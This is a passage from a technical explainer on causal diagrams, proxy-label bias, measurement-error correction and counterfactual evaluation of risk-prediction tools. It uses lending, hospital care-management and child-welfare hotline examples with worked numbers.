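Splitting variables by time is often a better solution, because nothing real has to go. Suzuki and colleagues point out that an earlier and a later value of the same quantity are separate variables. The infection on Monday (Y*₀) affects Tuesday's test result (X₁), which affects treatment on Wednesday (D₂), which affects the infection a month later (Y*₃). Monday's infection also affects the later one directly, so there is a back-door path:

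D₂ ← X₁ ← Y*₀ → Y*₃

Adjusting for the test result blocks this path. If the doctor also reacted to how pale the patient looked, a second path runs through U and stays open. Dating the variables also guards against treating a later measurement as an earlier one. Hernán and colleagues warn that a cancer already present when blood is measured may have changed the measurements.

Repeated decisions raise a harder problem. In another HIV example from Hernán and colleagues, doctors decide on treatment at two visits, based partly on the patient's CD4 count, a blood measure of immune strength. Treatment at the first visit raises the count at the second, where a low count makes treatment more likely. The patient's true immune damage, which nobody measures, affects both the count and the amount of virus in the blood at the end of the study.

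An analyst who doesn't adjust for the second count leaves a back-door path open between the second treatment and the outcome. But the second count is also a collider between the first treatment and the immune damage, so adjusting for it creates a false association between the first treatment and the outcome. An ordinary regression therefore can't give the effect of both treatments, with or without the count. A diagram with a single D would hide this problem. The same pattern could arise at a child welfare hotline, where an investigation after one call adds to the file that staff read when the next call comes in.

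### A loan application from start to finish

Rambachan and colleagues studied personal loans at Commonwealth Bank of Australia, using 372,346 applications from July 2017 to July 2019. The median loan was AU$10,000 and the median interest rate offered was 14.9%. The bank funded about a third of the applications, and 2.0% of the funded loans defaulted within five months.

The application supplies the applicant's income, occupation and credit history (X). The bank's decision (D) is either a refusal or an offer with a certain amount, duration and interest rate. The applicant then accepts or declines any offer. Rambachan and colleagues suggest that acceptance may depend on whether a competitor has also offered credit. Some applicants have good prospects (U) that the application doesn't show, and they are likely to get more competing offers and to be better at repaying. We can observe whether the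 loan is repaid only if the bank makes an offer and the applicant accepts it (S = 1).

Let the target Y* be whether the applicant would fail to repay over the life of the loan if the loan were granted. A refused applicant has no loan terms, so the target has to be defined for specific terms, such as AU$10,000 at 14.9%. The proxy Y is default within five months. Other lenders and researchers use a longer window. *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) counts a loan as defaulted if, within 24 months, the borrower pays less than the minimum due for three consecutive months. Under that definition, a five-month window would include only borrowers who started to fall behind by their third payment.

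If the bank bases its answer on the application alone, the diagram has these arrows:

- X → D, X → S and X → Y*, because the application affects the bank's answer, and an applicant's circumstances affect both acceptance and repayment.
- U → X, U → S and U → Y*, because good prospects tend to raise reported income, attract rival offers and make repayment easier.
- D → S and D → Y*, because a high interest rate puts some applicants off and makes the loan harder to repay for those who accept.
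- Y* → Y and D → Y, because failure to repay can show up as early default, and a loan with no payments due for six months can't default in five.

The bank sets a loan's terms, and they can affect repayment, so putting them in X with the applicant's characteristics is a mistake that hides an intervention effect. It is an easy mistake to make because the terms sit in the same row of the spreadsheet as the applicant's income. *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (Majumdar, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) points out that many fairness studies treat the terms this way. Suppose the bank charges one group of applicants a higher interest rate, and the higher payments push some of them into default. If the model includes the rate in X, the extra defaults will look like a sign that the applicants were risky. The bank could then use the model's prediction to justify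 the high rate that caused the defaults.

Majumdar and colleagues draw separate variables for applicants and terms to trace whether gender or race affects the terms and, through them, repayment. In *The Causal Learning of Retail Delinquency*, Huang, Leung and colleagues (2020) also assume that the lender's decision can change repayment. Using data from a company in online retail and lending, they found that methods that accounted for confounding made much smaller errors than standard ones. Some terms may need two variables, because the amount an applicant asks for belongs in X and the amount the bank grants belongs in D.

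A subtler mistake is to treat every approved loan as a funded one. Applicants also choose whether to take the loan, so unrecorded factors can affect which loans appear in the data even when the bank uses only the application. Rambachan and colleagues warn that researchers may understand the bank's decision well and still know little about the applicant's. Leaving out the applicant's choice omits the arrow U → S, and a made-up example shows how much error this can cause.

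Suppose the bank offers loans to 200 people with identical applications and tosses a coin to set each rate. Half get 10% and half get 15%. In each group of 100, 50 people have good prospects and a 2% chance of default, and 50 have poor prospects and a 10% chance. The rate itself has no effect on repayment. At 10%, everyone accepts, and 6% are expected to default. At 15%, 40 of the people with good prospects take a better offer elsewhere. Of the 60 who remain, 8.7% are expected to default.

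In the records, the higher rate would appear to cause defaults, although the bank set it at random and it causes none. A model trained on the 15% loans would also overestimate the risk for all hundred people offered that rate, which is still 6%. Keeping only funded loans means adjusting for S, a collider on the path D → S ← U → Y*. Epidemiologists call this selection bias, and an analyst whose diagram ended at the bank's approval would have no reason to look for it.

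The finished diagram doesn't show the size of the bias. It would look the same if one person had gone elsewhere instead of 40, or if the bank had funded nearly every application instead of a third. It doesn't show the direction of the bias either. If loan officers also interviewed applicants and turned away the evasive ones, funded applicants could be safer than the rest. Suzuki and colleagues describe rules for adding plus and minus signs to arrows, which can sometimes determine the direction of the bias, but only if each effect has the same sign whatever the values of the other causes.

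Another lender may need a different diagram. If it interviews applicants, the diagram needs an added arrow U → D. If it also offers everyone the same loan on the same terms, the arrow D → Y* should be removed, because the lender's decision no longer affects how hard the loan is to repay.

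## Judging and correcting a proxy outcome

To correct a proxy, an analyst needs to know how often it disagrees with the target. That takes two numbers. The false positive rate, α, is the chance that the proxy is 1 when the target is 0. The false negative rate, β, is the chance that the proxy is 0 when the target is 1. If both rates are the same whatever a person's recorded features, then

P(Y = 1 | x) = (1 − β) · P(Y* = 1 | x) + α · (1 − P(Y* = 1 | x))

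Suppose the clinic classifies each patient as high-need or not and high-cost or not, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.3. Among patients with a 40% chance of high need, 28% will have both high need and high cost (0.7 × 0.40), and another 6% will have high cost without high need (0.1 × 0.60). A model that predicts cost perfectly will therefore give these patients a score of 0.34.

Now suppose that a second group finds it harder to get care, so its β is 0.5. The same 40% risk produces a score of 0.26 in this group, so patients with equal need get different scores depending on their group. Patients in the second group with a 40% risk even rank below patients in the first group with a 30% risk, who score 0.28.

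Within one group the damage is smaller. As long as α + β is less than 1, the score rises with the true risk, so the ranking is right even though the scores are wrong. An analyst who knows the two rates can also reverse the error:

P(Y* = 1 | x) = (P(Y = 1 | x) − α) / (1 − α − β)

This turns both 0.34 in the first group and 0.26 in the second back into 0.40. But the division magnifies errors in the score. If chance variation puts the second group's score at 0.28 instead of 0.26, the corrected risk is 0.45. Real proxies can be much worse. *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2023) re-examined cost as a proxy for need in the hospital programme and estimated α at 0.37 and β at 0.38. With those rates, a one-point error in the score becomes a four-point error in the corrected risk.

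### Errors that depend on something else

The equation assumes that, among people with the same true outcome, nothing else about them affects the chance of an error. *Causal Diagrams and Measurement Bias* (Hernán and Cole, 2009) shows how to draw the cases where this fails, using the example of a study of whether statins, a type of cholesterol drug, damage the liver. The diagram has the true treatment, the true outcome and a recorded version of each. Each recorded version has an error variable, which stands for everything else that affects the recorded value.

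Errors are dependent if they share a cause. For example, a patient with a poor memory may misreport both her medication and her illness in a phone interview. Errors are differential if the true value of one variable affects the error in the other. Doctors who suspect that statins harm the liver may monitor statin users more closely, and so find more of their liver problems. These two distinctions give four types of error. The mildest is neither dependent nor differential, and includes haphazard typing mistakes. Sources use these terms differently. *Methods in causal inference. Part 3* uses "correlated" for errors with a shared cause, and "dependent" for cases where an error in one variable influences the measurement of another.

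If the treatment has no effect, the mildest errors, which are independent and nondifferential, won't create an association in the records, but dependent or differential errors can. When the treatment does have an effect, Hernán and Cole warn that even the mildest errors can make it look larger or smaller, or reverse a trend.

In algorithm-assisted decisions, the organisation usually knows what it decided, so most of the measurement error is in the outcome. That error may depend on the decision (if enrolled patients are monitored more closely, for example), on a feature such as distance from the clinic, or on the patient's race. Each of these dependencies adds an arrow into the proxy outcome Y that bypasses the true outcome Y*.

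### A test for bias between groups

Mhasawade, D’Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, use the missing or extra arrow to test whether a proxy is biased across groups. If the target Y* causes the proxy Y, as need causes cost, the proxy is unbiased when Y is independent of group membership G given Y*. Equally sick patients then have the same chance of high cost in both groups. The clinic's proxy fails this test because β differs between the groups.

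Some proxies are causes of the target. For example, a clinic might use blood pressure this year as a proxy for a stroke in the next ten years. Here the roles of proxy and target reverse, and the proxy is unbiased when the target Y* is independent of group G given the proxy Y, meaning that people with the same blood pressure have the same risk of a stroke in both groups. This fails if one group smokes more, since smoking also raises the risk of a stroke by routes other than blood pressure.

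The test is meant to show when a developer can check a score's fairness against the proxy and draw a conclusion about the target. Mhasawade and colleagues use a definition of fairness called sufficiency, which requires that people with the same score have the same outcome rate in every group.

| Proxy | What follows in general | What follows only with further assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Unbiased, caused by the target | If the score is unfair for the proxy, it is unfair for the target | If it is fair for the proxy, it is fair for the target |
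| Unbiased, a cause of the target | If the score is fair for the proxy, it is fair for the target | If it is unfair for the proxy, it is unfair for the target |
| Biased, in either direction | Nothing | If the score is fair for the proxy, it is unfair for the target |

The middle column applies only to diagrams where the recorded features affect the later of the two variables solely through the earlier one. If distance from the clinic lowers cost among equally sick patients, the guarantee for cost no longer holds.

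The further assumptions mostly exclude proxies that are too noisy to reveal a difference, and coincidences in which two biases cancel. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.3 in both groups, a ten-point gap in true risk shrinks to six points in the records. If α + β were 1, the gap would vanish. So for yes-or-no outcomes with the same error rates for everyone, the only assumption missing from the first row is that α + β is not 1. Even then, a small sample could miss the gap.

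The bottom row is the most troubling because good performance on the proxy can indicate poor performance on the true outcome. If a developer calibrates the score for the two earlier groups, with β of 0.3 and 0.5, so that 0.34 corresponds to a 34% rate of high cost in both, the true risk of high need at that score is 40% in the first group and 60% in the second.

Mhasawade and colleagues checked the table with simulations based on four diagrams, each with 10,000 cases. Models trained on a biased proxy were fair for that proxy but unfair for the true outcome. Testing against unbiased proxies revealed the problem, and the less noisy of two showed it more clearly. This confirms the reasoning, but the test requires at least one proxy known to be unbiased, which can't be identified from the records.

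### Cost as a proxy for medical need

The hospital programme is the best-known real case. Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, where enrolment became automatic, Black patients had 26.3% more active chronic conditions than White patients, with averages of 4.8 and 3.8. In a simulation, they replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%.

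The bias came from using cost as the label. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Their care involved less spending on surgery and specialists, and more on emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers such as transport, work and childcare, less trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. Any of these would add an arrow from race to cost that bypasses need.

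The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because a patient who can't get to a doctor won't get a diagnosis. If Black patients more often go undiagnosed, the true gap in health is larger than the recorded one. Laboratory results and vital signs were consistent with the count. At the same score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

To see how much the label mattered, the team trained three new models on the same features, which excluded race, and looked at the 3% of patients with the highest scores from each model.

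| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three labels are defensible. The models differed by only a few points in the costs and illnesses they captured, but the share of Black patients nearly doubled. The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

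Doctors' judgement did much less to correct the problem. Of the patients who actually enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random among patients with similar scores. Picking those with the most predicted chronic conditions within each score band would have raised the Black share to 26.9%.

A developer trying to make the model fair could have made it less fair by looking only at cost. Mhasawade and colleagues trained a cost model on an artificial version of the hospital's data, which Obermeyer's team had released in place of the real data to protect patients' privacy. When the model didn't use race, White patients had higher costs than Black patients with the same score. Adding race roughly closed that gap but widened the gap in chronic conditions, because the model then predicted Black patients' lower costs more accurately.

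### When an extra feature makes predictions worse

Race is one example of a wider problem. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving a model every available feature can do harm when the label is a proxy. Developers often do this because they assume that useless features are harmless.

The main example is arrest as a proxy for crime. In a hypothetical case, a woman and a man were each arrested twice last year. She lives where police catch half of all offences, so she committed four, while he lives where they catch a quarter, so he committed eight. The average is four offences in both neighbourhoods, and people tend to move halfway back to the average, so this year she will commit four and he will commit six. At the same catch rates, that means two arrests for her and one and a half for him.

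Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a more heavily policed neighbourhood. In the diagram, past arrests are a collider between past crime and policing, so among people with the same number of arrests, heavier policing goes with less crime. A model that uses their neighbourhoods will correctly predict more arrests for the more heavily policed person, but reading this as a prediction of crime puts the two in the wrong order. A model that uses only their past arrests will score them equally, which is also wrong but less so.

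The mathematics is short. Let W be the extra feature, X the other features and Ŷ the prediction of the proxy from both. When both models predict the proxy as well as their features allow, adding W changes the mean squared error for the target by

V − 2C

V, which is never negative, is the amount by which W reduces the unexplained variance of the proxy. C is the average covariance between Ŷ and Y* among people with the same X. If the proxy equals the target, C equals V and the extra feature helps. A feature that changes the predictions makes them worse whenever C is less than half of V, which includes every case where C is zero or negative.

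When the prediction is linear in W, this gives a simple rule, which is to leave out any feature whose relationships with the proxy and the target, given the other features, have opposite signs. Developers can check the sign for the proxy in their data, but they have to assume the sign for the target because the target is unobserved.

The team's analysis of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county shows how much depends on that assumption. The records contained later arrests but not later crimes, so the team simulated the crimes under a range of assumptions. The model without neighbourhood did better if people from heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests, and worse if they were sufficiently more likely to offend.

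The result for the care programme is firmer because its data include a measure of health. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 features and one with only the 128 that described current health. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. It also selected more Black patients. Extra features usually help, however, if the proxy differs from the target only by independent random noise.

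### Measurement and prediction as separate steps

In all these cases, the model predicts its label well, but the label is wrong. In *Ground(less) Truth*, Guerdan and colleagues suggest that developers use separate models for measurement and prediction. The measurement model combines recorded information, such as features, past decisions and one or more proxies, into a best estimate of the target. The prediction model then learns to predict that estimate from the features available when the tool is in use.

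Developers can easily test the prediction model by setting some cases aside and checking how well it predicts them. But this test compares the predictions with the estimated target, so high accuracy doesn't show that the estimate is good. The measurement model rests on assumptions because nobody has the true values to compare it with. Every tool has a measurement model, even if its developers never wrote it down. Developers who train a tool directly on cost, for example, are in effect assuming that cost and need are the same thing.

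Other measurement models make assumptions that are easier to argue about. Guerdan and colleagues cite a method by De-Arteaga and colleagues that uses the experts' decision as the label where the experts consistently agree, and the recorded outcome elsewhere. This helps if the experts are right when they agree, but does harm if they share a prejudice.

Developers can still gather evidence about a measurement model. They can train a model on one proxy and test it on others, as Obermeyer's team did with cost and chronic conditions. A hotline could train on foster care placements and check whether the scores also predict hospital visits for injuries. Good results across several proxies are encouraging, unless all of them miss the same families. Developers can also simulate data with a known error and check whether the method recovers the truth, though this tests the method only under the kind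 of error they thought of. With sensitivity analysis, they can estimate how large the error would have to be to overturn a conclusion without guessing what kind of error it is.

### Learning the error rates

The correction formula needs values for α and β. The most direct source is a validation sample, a subset of cases for which someone measures the target as well as the proxy. *How to develop causal directed acyclic graphs for observational health research* points out that correcting measurement error usually requires information of this kind that the original study didn't collect.

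Suppose doctors examine 200 patients chosen at random. They find that 80 have high need, and 24 of those had low costs. The other 120 do not have high need, but 12 of them had high costs. The estimates are β = 24/80 = 0.3 and α = 12/120 = 0.1. With so few patients, β could easily be as low as 0.2 or as high as 0.4, so a score of 0.34 could mean a true risk anywhere from 34% to 48%. Estimating α and β separately for each group would require a sample at least this large from each.

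The clinic should carry over the error rates from the sample, not the share of high-cost patients who had high need, because that share depends on how common high need is. With the same α and β, the share is 82% when 40% of patients have high need and 44% when 10% do.

Using a validation sample requires assuming that the careful measurement is correct and that the sampled cases have the same error rates as the rest. The second assumption fails if the doctors examine only patients who come to the clinic, because the bills miss the need of those who stay away. For some targets, such as undetected crime, no careful measurement may exist.

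If the clinic has several imperfect proxies, it can try to estimate their error rates from how often they agree. Latent class analysis, a method from the social sciences, treats the target as a hidden category. Three yes-or-no proxies can give eight patterns of answers, whose frequencies supply seven independent numbers. The seven unknowns are two error rates for each proxy and how common the target is. The Hui–Walter method, from medical testing, needs only two tests, but they must be used in two populations where the condition is not equally common. That gives six numbers and six unknowns, provided each test has the same error rates in both populations.

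The main assumption in latent class analysis is that the proxies are independent given the target, so they have no common cause except Y*. The usual form of Hui–Walter assumes the same of its tests. Medical records can easily violate this assumption. Suppose 40 of 100 patients with high need can't get to the clinic, and bills, diagnoses and prescriptions all miss these 40 and identify the other 60. The three proxies agree perfectly, so the analysis will estimate their error rates as zero, although β is 0.4 for each. An analyst who used Hui–Walter with Black and White patients as the two populations would also be assuming that the error rates don't differ by race, which is what is in doubt.

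In their paper on counterfactual prediction, Guerdan and colleagues use anchor assumptions, which are outside knowledge about the true risk at particular points. The error model is a straight line with two unknowns, so two different points on the line determine it.

| Anchor | Assumption | What the records show if α = 0.1 and β = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Some kind of patient has no risk of the target outcome | The lowest recorded risk is 0.10, which equals α |
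| Maximum | Some kind of patient is certain to have the outcome | The highest recorded risk is 0.70, which equals 1 − β |
| Base rate | The average true risk is known, here 20% | The average recorded risk is 0.22, which equals 0.8α + 0.2(1 − β) |

An analyst can calculate both error rates from any two of the three anchors (minimum, maximum and base rate). A highly accurate negative test could justify a minimum anchor, and a biopsy a maximum. Studies of how many heart attacks go undiagnosed could supply a base rate. One anchor is enough if the analyst knows one of the error rates and the anchor provides information beyond that rate.

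Anchors fail when the extreme cases aren't as extreme as the analyst thinks. If the safest patients really have a 5% risk and the sickest 80%, the recorded risks run from 0.13 to 0.58. The analyst will take α to be 0.13 and β to be 0.42, and correct a score of 0.34 to a risk of 47% instead of 40%. A model's lowest and highest predictions are also the most likely to be flukes. The approach also assumes that error rates don't vary with the recorded features. If they differ between groups, each group needs its own pair of anchors.

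Guerdan and colleagues tested the approach in a simulation with 60,000 cases, where the minimum and maximum anchors held exactly. Across five combinations of error rates, their corrected model was right 73% to 75% of the time when it used the true rates and 65% to 69% when it used estimated rates. An uncorrected model was right 51% to 75% of the time. It did best when α and β were both 0.2, where it was more accurate than even the model corrected with the true rates. When the two error rates are equal, a true risk of 50% still appears as 50%, so yes-or-no predictions with a cut-off at 50% lose little accuracy. Correction is most useful when one kind of error is much more common than the other.

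### Audit studies of biased labels

Some labels are human decisions, such as whether an employer called an applicant back for an interview. A model trained on them will copy any discrimination they contain. In an audit study, researchers send employers fictitious applications and assign a characteristic such as age at random. Random assignment makes applicants of different ages equally qualified on average, so a difference in callbacks measures the effect of age on the label.

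*The Illusion of Fairness*, by Sariola, Button and colleagues, used an audit that sent 40,208 CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. To repair the labels, the team estimated how much each applicant's age had affected the chance of a callback. They then changed some younger applicants' callbacks to rejections, and the same number of older applicants' rejections to callbacks, until both age groups had the same callback rate.

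They used the repaired labels to test a common remedy, which is to delete rejected older applicants from the training data at random until both groups have the same callback rate. They measured fairness by the gap in false positive rates, which is how much more often the model selected younger applicants than older ones among those labelled as rejected. One type of model trained on the reduced data appeared to favour older applicants by 3 percentage points when judged against the original labels, but favoured younger applicants by 4 points when judged against the repaired ones. A neural network favoured younger applicants by nearly 10 points on the repaired labels. Also training the first model on repaired labels reduced its gap to under 2 points, with a small loss of accuracy.

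The last result is weaker than it looks because the same procedure corrected both the training and test labels, which gives an advantage to a model trained on the corrected labels. The procedure itself is also questionable. It was meant to correct the labels of older applicants who would have got a callback if they had been younger, but the published algorithm picks those for whom age mattered least.

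The audit is strong evidence of discrimination, but it gives less information than α and β would. It shows that the two callback rates should be equal, but not whether both should be 14%, 19% or something in between. A shared rate of about 16% comes from choosing to change equal numbers of labels in each direction. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they have no true measure of applicants' quality, so an employer who ignored age but judged everyone badly would pass the audit. Audits also work only when researchers can invent the cases. They can send an employer a fictitious CV, but they can't observe whether a fictitious defendant reoffends.

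## Allowing for the effect of past decisions on the outcome

Even a perfectly measured outcome can mislead if past decisions changed it. To isolate this problem, let Y be the target itself, recorded for everyone, and let the diagram contain only X → D, X → Y and D → Y. For example, suppose a hospital has records of 2,000 patients at risk of a stroke, half in group A and half in group B, and the group is the only recorded feature.

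| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of stroke without treatment | 60% | 30% |
| Risk of stroke with treatment | 10% | 20% |
| Share whom doctors treated | 90% | 10% |
| Recorded risk | 15% | 29% |

The recorded risk is an average of the risks with and without treatment, weighted by the share of each group that was treated. For group A it is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 60% = 15%, and for group B it is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 30% = 29%. A model that predicts these records perfectly will rank group B as riskier, although group A is twice as likely to have a stroke without treatment. Treatment also lowers the risk by 50 percentage points in group A, against 10 in group B, so the ranking is also wrong for a hospital that wants to treat the people who would benefit most.

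### Training on untreated cases

Adjusting for the group closes the only back-door path here, so the earlier identification result applies:

E[Y(0) | X] = E[Y | X, D = 0]

Untreated patients had strokes at rates of 60% in group A and 30% in group B, which ranks the groups correctly. Developers can estimate these rates with any ordinary prediction method if they train it only on untreated cases. Coston and colleagues call the result a counterfactual model and a model trained on every case an observational model.

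The equation fails if the features leave a back-door path open. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of PREDICT, a model trained on the records of over 400,000 people in New Zealand. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it estimates an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If the user changes the entry to "no medication", the estimate drops to 8%. Stopping the medication is very unlikely to lower her risk. The estimates probably differ because past episodes of high blood pressure, which the model omits, led to the prescription and also raise the risk. A model trained only on people without the medication would give about the same 8%.

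The equation can also fail if the extra features are effects of the decision. A British study of more than 17 million adults found that current smokers had a lower risk of death from covid-19 after adjusting for factors that included respiratory disease. Smoking causes respiratory disease, so adjusting for the disease hides part of smoking's harm. According to van Geloven and colleagues, policy-makers at first took the result to mean that smoking was protective, and France almost excluded smokers from its shielding policies.

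Treatment that starts after a risk prediction is easy to overlook. QRISK3, which British doctors use when deciding whether to prescribe statins, estimates the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Its developers ignored statins that people started during those ten years, so a low score may partly reflect the effect of later treatment. Excluding everyone who later started statins would not fix this. Someone who has a heart attack in the first year has had little time to start them, so the people excluded would mostly be those who stayed well for longer.

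Developers sometimes train models on the wrong group of patients. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 58 studies that predicted outcomes of ECMO, in which a machine does the work of the heart and lungs. All 58 used only patients who had received ECMO, although the stated main aim of 11 was to help doctors decide whether to start it.

### Testing against outcomes nobody recorded

A model that predicts counterfactual outcomes must also be tested against counterfactual outcomes. Suppose one model flags everyone in group A as high-risk, and another flags everyone in group B. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of true cases that a model flags.

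| Outcomes used in the test | Recall if the model flags group A | Recall if it flags group B |
|---|---|---|
| All recorded outcomes | 34% | 66% |
| Recorded outcomes of untreated patients | 18% | 82% |
| Outcomes everyone would have without treatment | 67% | 33% |

The last row is the one that matters, and both tests a developer could easily run favour the wrong model. The test on untreated patients measures the right outcome but in the wrong mix of people, because 100 of them come from group A and 900 from group B. Coston and colleagues describe how this can happen at a child welfare hotline. Staff more often investigate families with a history of abuse, whose files are also longer. A model may predict risk more accurately for those families than for families with short files, who make up more of the uninvestigated cases.

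Coston and colleagues correct the mixture with a doubly robust estimator. It replaces each person's outcome with an adjusted value:

φ = ŝ₀(X) + [(1 − D) / (1 − π̂(X))] · (Y − ŝ₀(X))

The first term, ŝ₀(X), is the predicted risk without treatment, from a model trained on untreated cases. For a treated person, 1 − D is zero, so only the prediction remains. For an untreated person, the formula adds the prediction error, Y − ŝ₀(X), divided by 1 − π̂(X), the estimated chance that someone with these features goes untreated. In group A that chance is 10%, so each untreated patient's error is multiplied by ten to represent that patient and nine similar patients whom doctors treated.

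Averaging φ over everyone estimates the outcome rate without treatment. Suppose the model predicts a rate of 40% for group A when the true rate is 60%. The untreated patients' outcomes then exceed the prediction by 20 points on average. φ multiplies these differences by ten, and a tenth of the group is untreated, so averaging over the whole group adds 20 points and gives 60%. Now suppose the prediction is right, but the estimated chance of going untreated is 20% instead of 10%. The prediction errors average zero, so the wrong weight doesn't change the estimate. If both are wrong, the correction adds only 10 points and the estimate is 50%. The estimator is called doubly robust because only one of the two models has to be right.

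The same adjusted values give the usual measures of performance. Let Ŷ be 1 if the model under test flags a person and 0 if it doesn't.

| Measure | What it means here | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share flagged, among people who would have the outcome without treatment | Average of Ŷ · φ, divided by the average of φ |
| Precision | Share who would have the outcome without treatment, among people flagged | Average of φ among people flagged |
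| Calibration | Whether, say, 20% to 30% of people with scores in that range would have the outcome without treatment | Average of φ among people with those scores |

For the model that flags group A, the average of Ŷ · φ is 0.30 and the average of φ is 0.45, so the correct recall is 0.30 / 0.45, or 67%. Replacing φ with 1 − φ in the recall formula gives the false positive rate.

Values of φ are meaningful only when averaged. For example, an untreated patient in group A who has a stroke gets a value of 4.6, and one who doesn't gets −5.4. If very few people of some kind go untreated, a few such values will dominate the estimate. Double robustness also doesn't protect against an unrecorded common cause of treatment and outcome, which would make both models wrong in a way that can't be detected from the data.

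### Simulated cases and real hotline calls

Coston and colleagues first tried their method on 100,000 simulated cases, for which they knew both potential outcomes. Treatment cut everyone's risk by 90%, but 71% of one group received it and only 40% of the other. The outcome occurred in 17% of the records. It would have occurred in 40% if no one had been treated and in 4% if everyone had.

The observational model looked better than the counterfactual one when judged by recorded outcomes, but the counterfactual model was better when judged by the true outcomes without treatment. The doubly robust estimates came closest to the result based on true outcomes. Adding the treatment to the observational model as a feature did not solve the problem. The simulation was a favourable test, however, because the models for risk and treatment had the same mathematical form as the process that generated the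 data.

The test on real data used more than 30,000 calls to the hotline in Allegheny County, with over 1,000 features for each call. The outcome to predict was another referral within six months if staff did not investigate. The county's own tool predicts removal from home, but that outcome is recorded only for investigated families, so it can't be used to estimate the risk when staff do not investigate.

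The three tests again gave different results. The observational model did better against recorded outcomes, and uninvestigated cases alone showed no difference between the two models. On the doubly robust test, the counterfactual model did better, separating high from low risk more accurately, and was well calibrated. The observational model underestimated risk, especially for families the county had investigated. Against recorded outcomes, the counterfactual model seemed poorly calibrated across racial groups, because staff investigated Black families more often and the investigations lowered their recorded risk. On the doubly robust test, it was well calibrated for both Black and White families.

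Nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so Coston and colleagues could not check these results against the truth and looked for indirect evidence in social workers' decisions. If social workers judge risk competently, risk should rise with each step, from no investigation to investigation, then services, then removal of the child. The counterfactual model's scores rose in that order, but the observational model classified more cases as high-risk among families who had not been investigated than in any other group.

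They also tested how well each model predicted removal from home, which neither had learned to predict. The observational model had an AUC of 0.48, slightly worse than guessing, and the counterfactual model had 0.62. At the time, staff investigated about half of all calls. If they had investigated the half with the highest observational scores, they would have included only about 50% of the children later removed. With the counterfactual scores, they would have included 73%.

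This is good evidence that the observational model was poor, but weaker evidence that the counterfactual model was good. An AUROC of 0.62 is modest, and agreement with social workers supports the model only if the workers were right. The method also assumes no unmeasured confounding. Coston and colleagues find this plausible because the data include the staff's own ratings of risk and danger, but acknowledge that no one can test it. Re-referral is an imperfect proxy for maltreatment.

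### Error rates when only some people get help

Past decisions can also make a fair model look unfair. Coston and colleagues imagine teachers who use a model to decide which pupils need tutoring before an exam. Every pupil who is tutored passes, but the sessions clash with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend.

Suppose that 40 of 100 boys and 40 of 100 girls would fail without tutoring, and the model flags exactly those 80 pupils. Twenty of the flagged boys attend the sessions and pass, while all the flagged girls fail. In the records, 80 boys passed, and the model had flagged 20 of them, which gives a false positive rate of 25%. For girls the rate is zero. On a standard fairness check, the model would appear to label boys wrongly, though it made no mistakes about who needed help.

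Giving everyone equal access may not remove the difference. In a second classroom, the sessions take place at lunch and both sexes attend, but the tutor's methods work only for boys. The recorded false positive rate is again higher for boys. Coston and colleagues therefore define the error rates by the outcome that would have occurred without help, and by that definition the model is equally accurate for both sexes in both classrooms.

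Other researchers use "counterfactual fairness" in a different sense, to ask whether a person would have received the same decision if they had been of another sex or race. Coston and colleagues argue that applying this test can do harm when the decision is whether to offer help. If a girl is likely to fail because her earlier teachers neglected girls, treating her as though she had always been a boy could deny her the tutor she needs.

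They also prove when equality between groups in the recorded outcomes guarantees equality in the outcomes without help. For base rates, the guarantee holds under two conditions. Among people with the same outcome without help, both groups must have been equally likely to receive help. The groups must also match in how often they received help and in how their outcomes with help relate to receiving it. Otherwise, base rates can be equal on both measures only if several terms cancel exactly, which there is rarely a reason to expect. The conditions are stricter for false positive and false negative rates.

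In the simulated data, Coston and colleagues applied a common method of equalising error rates to the counterfactual model. The method balances a score-based version of the false negative rate, which is the average of one minus the score among people who have the outcome.

| Group | Recorded outcome, before | Recorded outcome, after | Outcome without treatment, before | Outcome without treatment, after |
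|---|---|---|---|---|
| More often treated | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Less often treated | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

The adjustment removed a two-point gap in the records but created a six-point gap in the outcomes without treatment. It most harmed the group that had already received less treatment. Coston and colleagues did not repeat this experiment on the hotline data, where base rates and error rates were already balanced by race, so the size of the effect in practice remains unclear.

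### Monitoring a tool that changes care

The records considered so far come from before a tool was in use. Once doctors see the tool's score, D_A, the diagram gains the route X → D_A → D → Y. The risks with and without treatment may stay the same for every kind of patient, but the recorded risk changes because different people get treatment. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) lengthens this route by separating the use of the model, the clinician's decision, the treatment and the outcome, because clinicians may change a recommendation and hospitals may not deliver the treatment the clinician chose.

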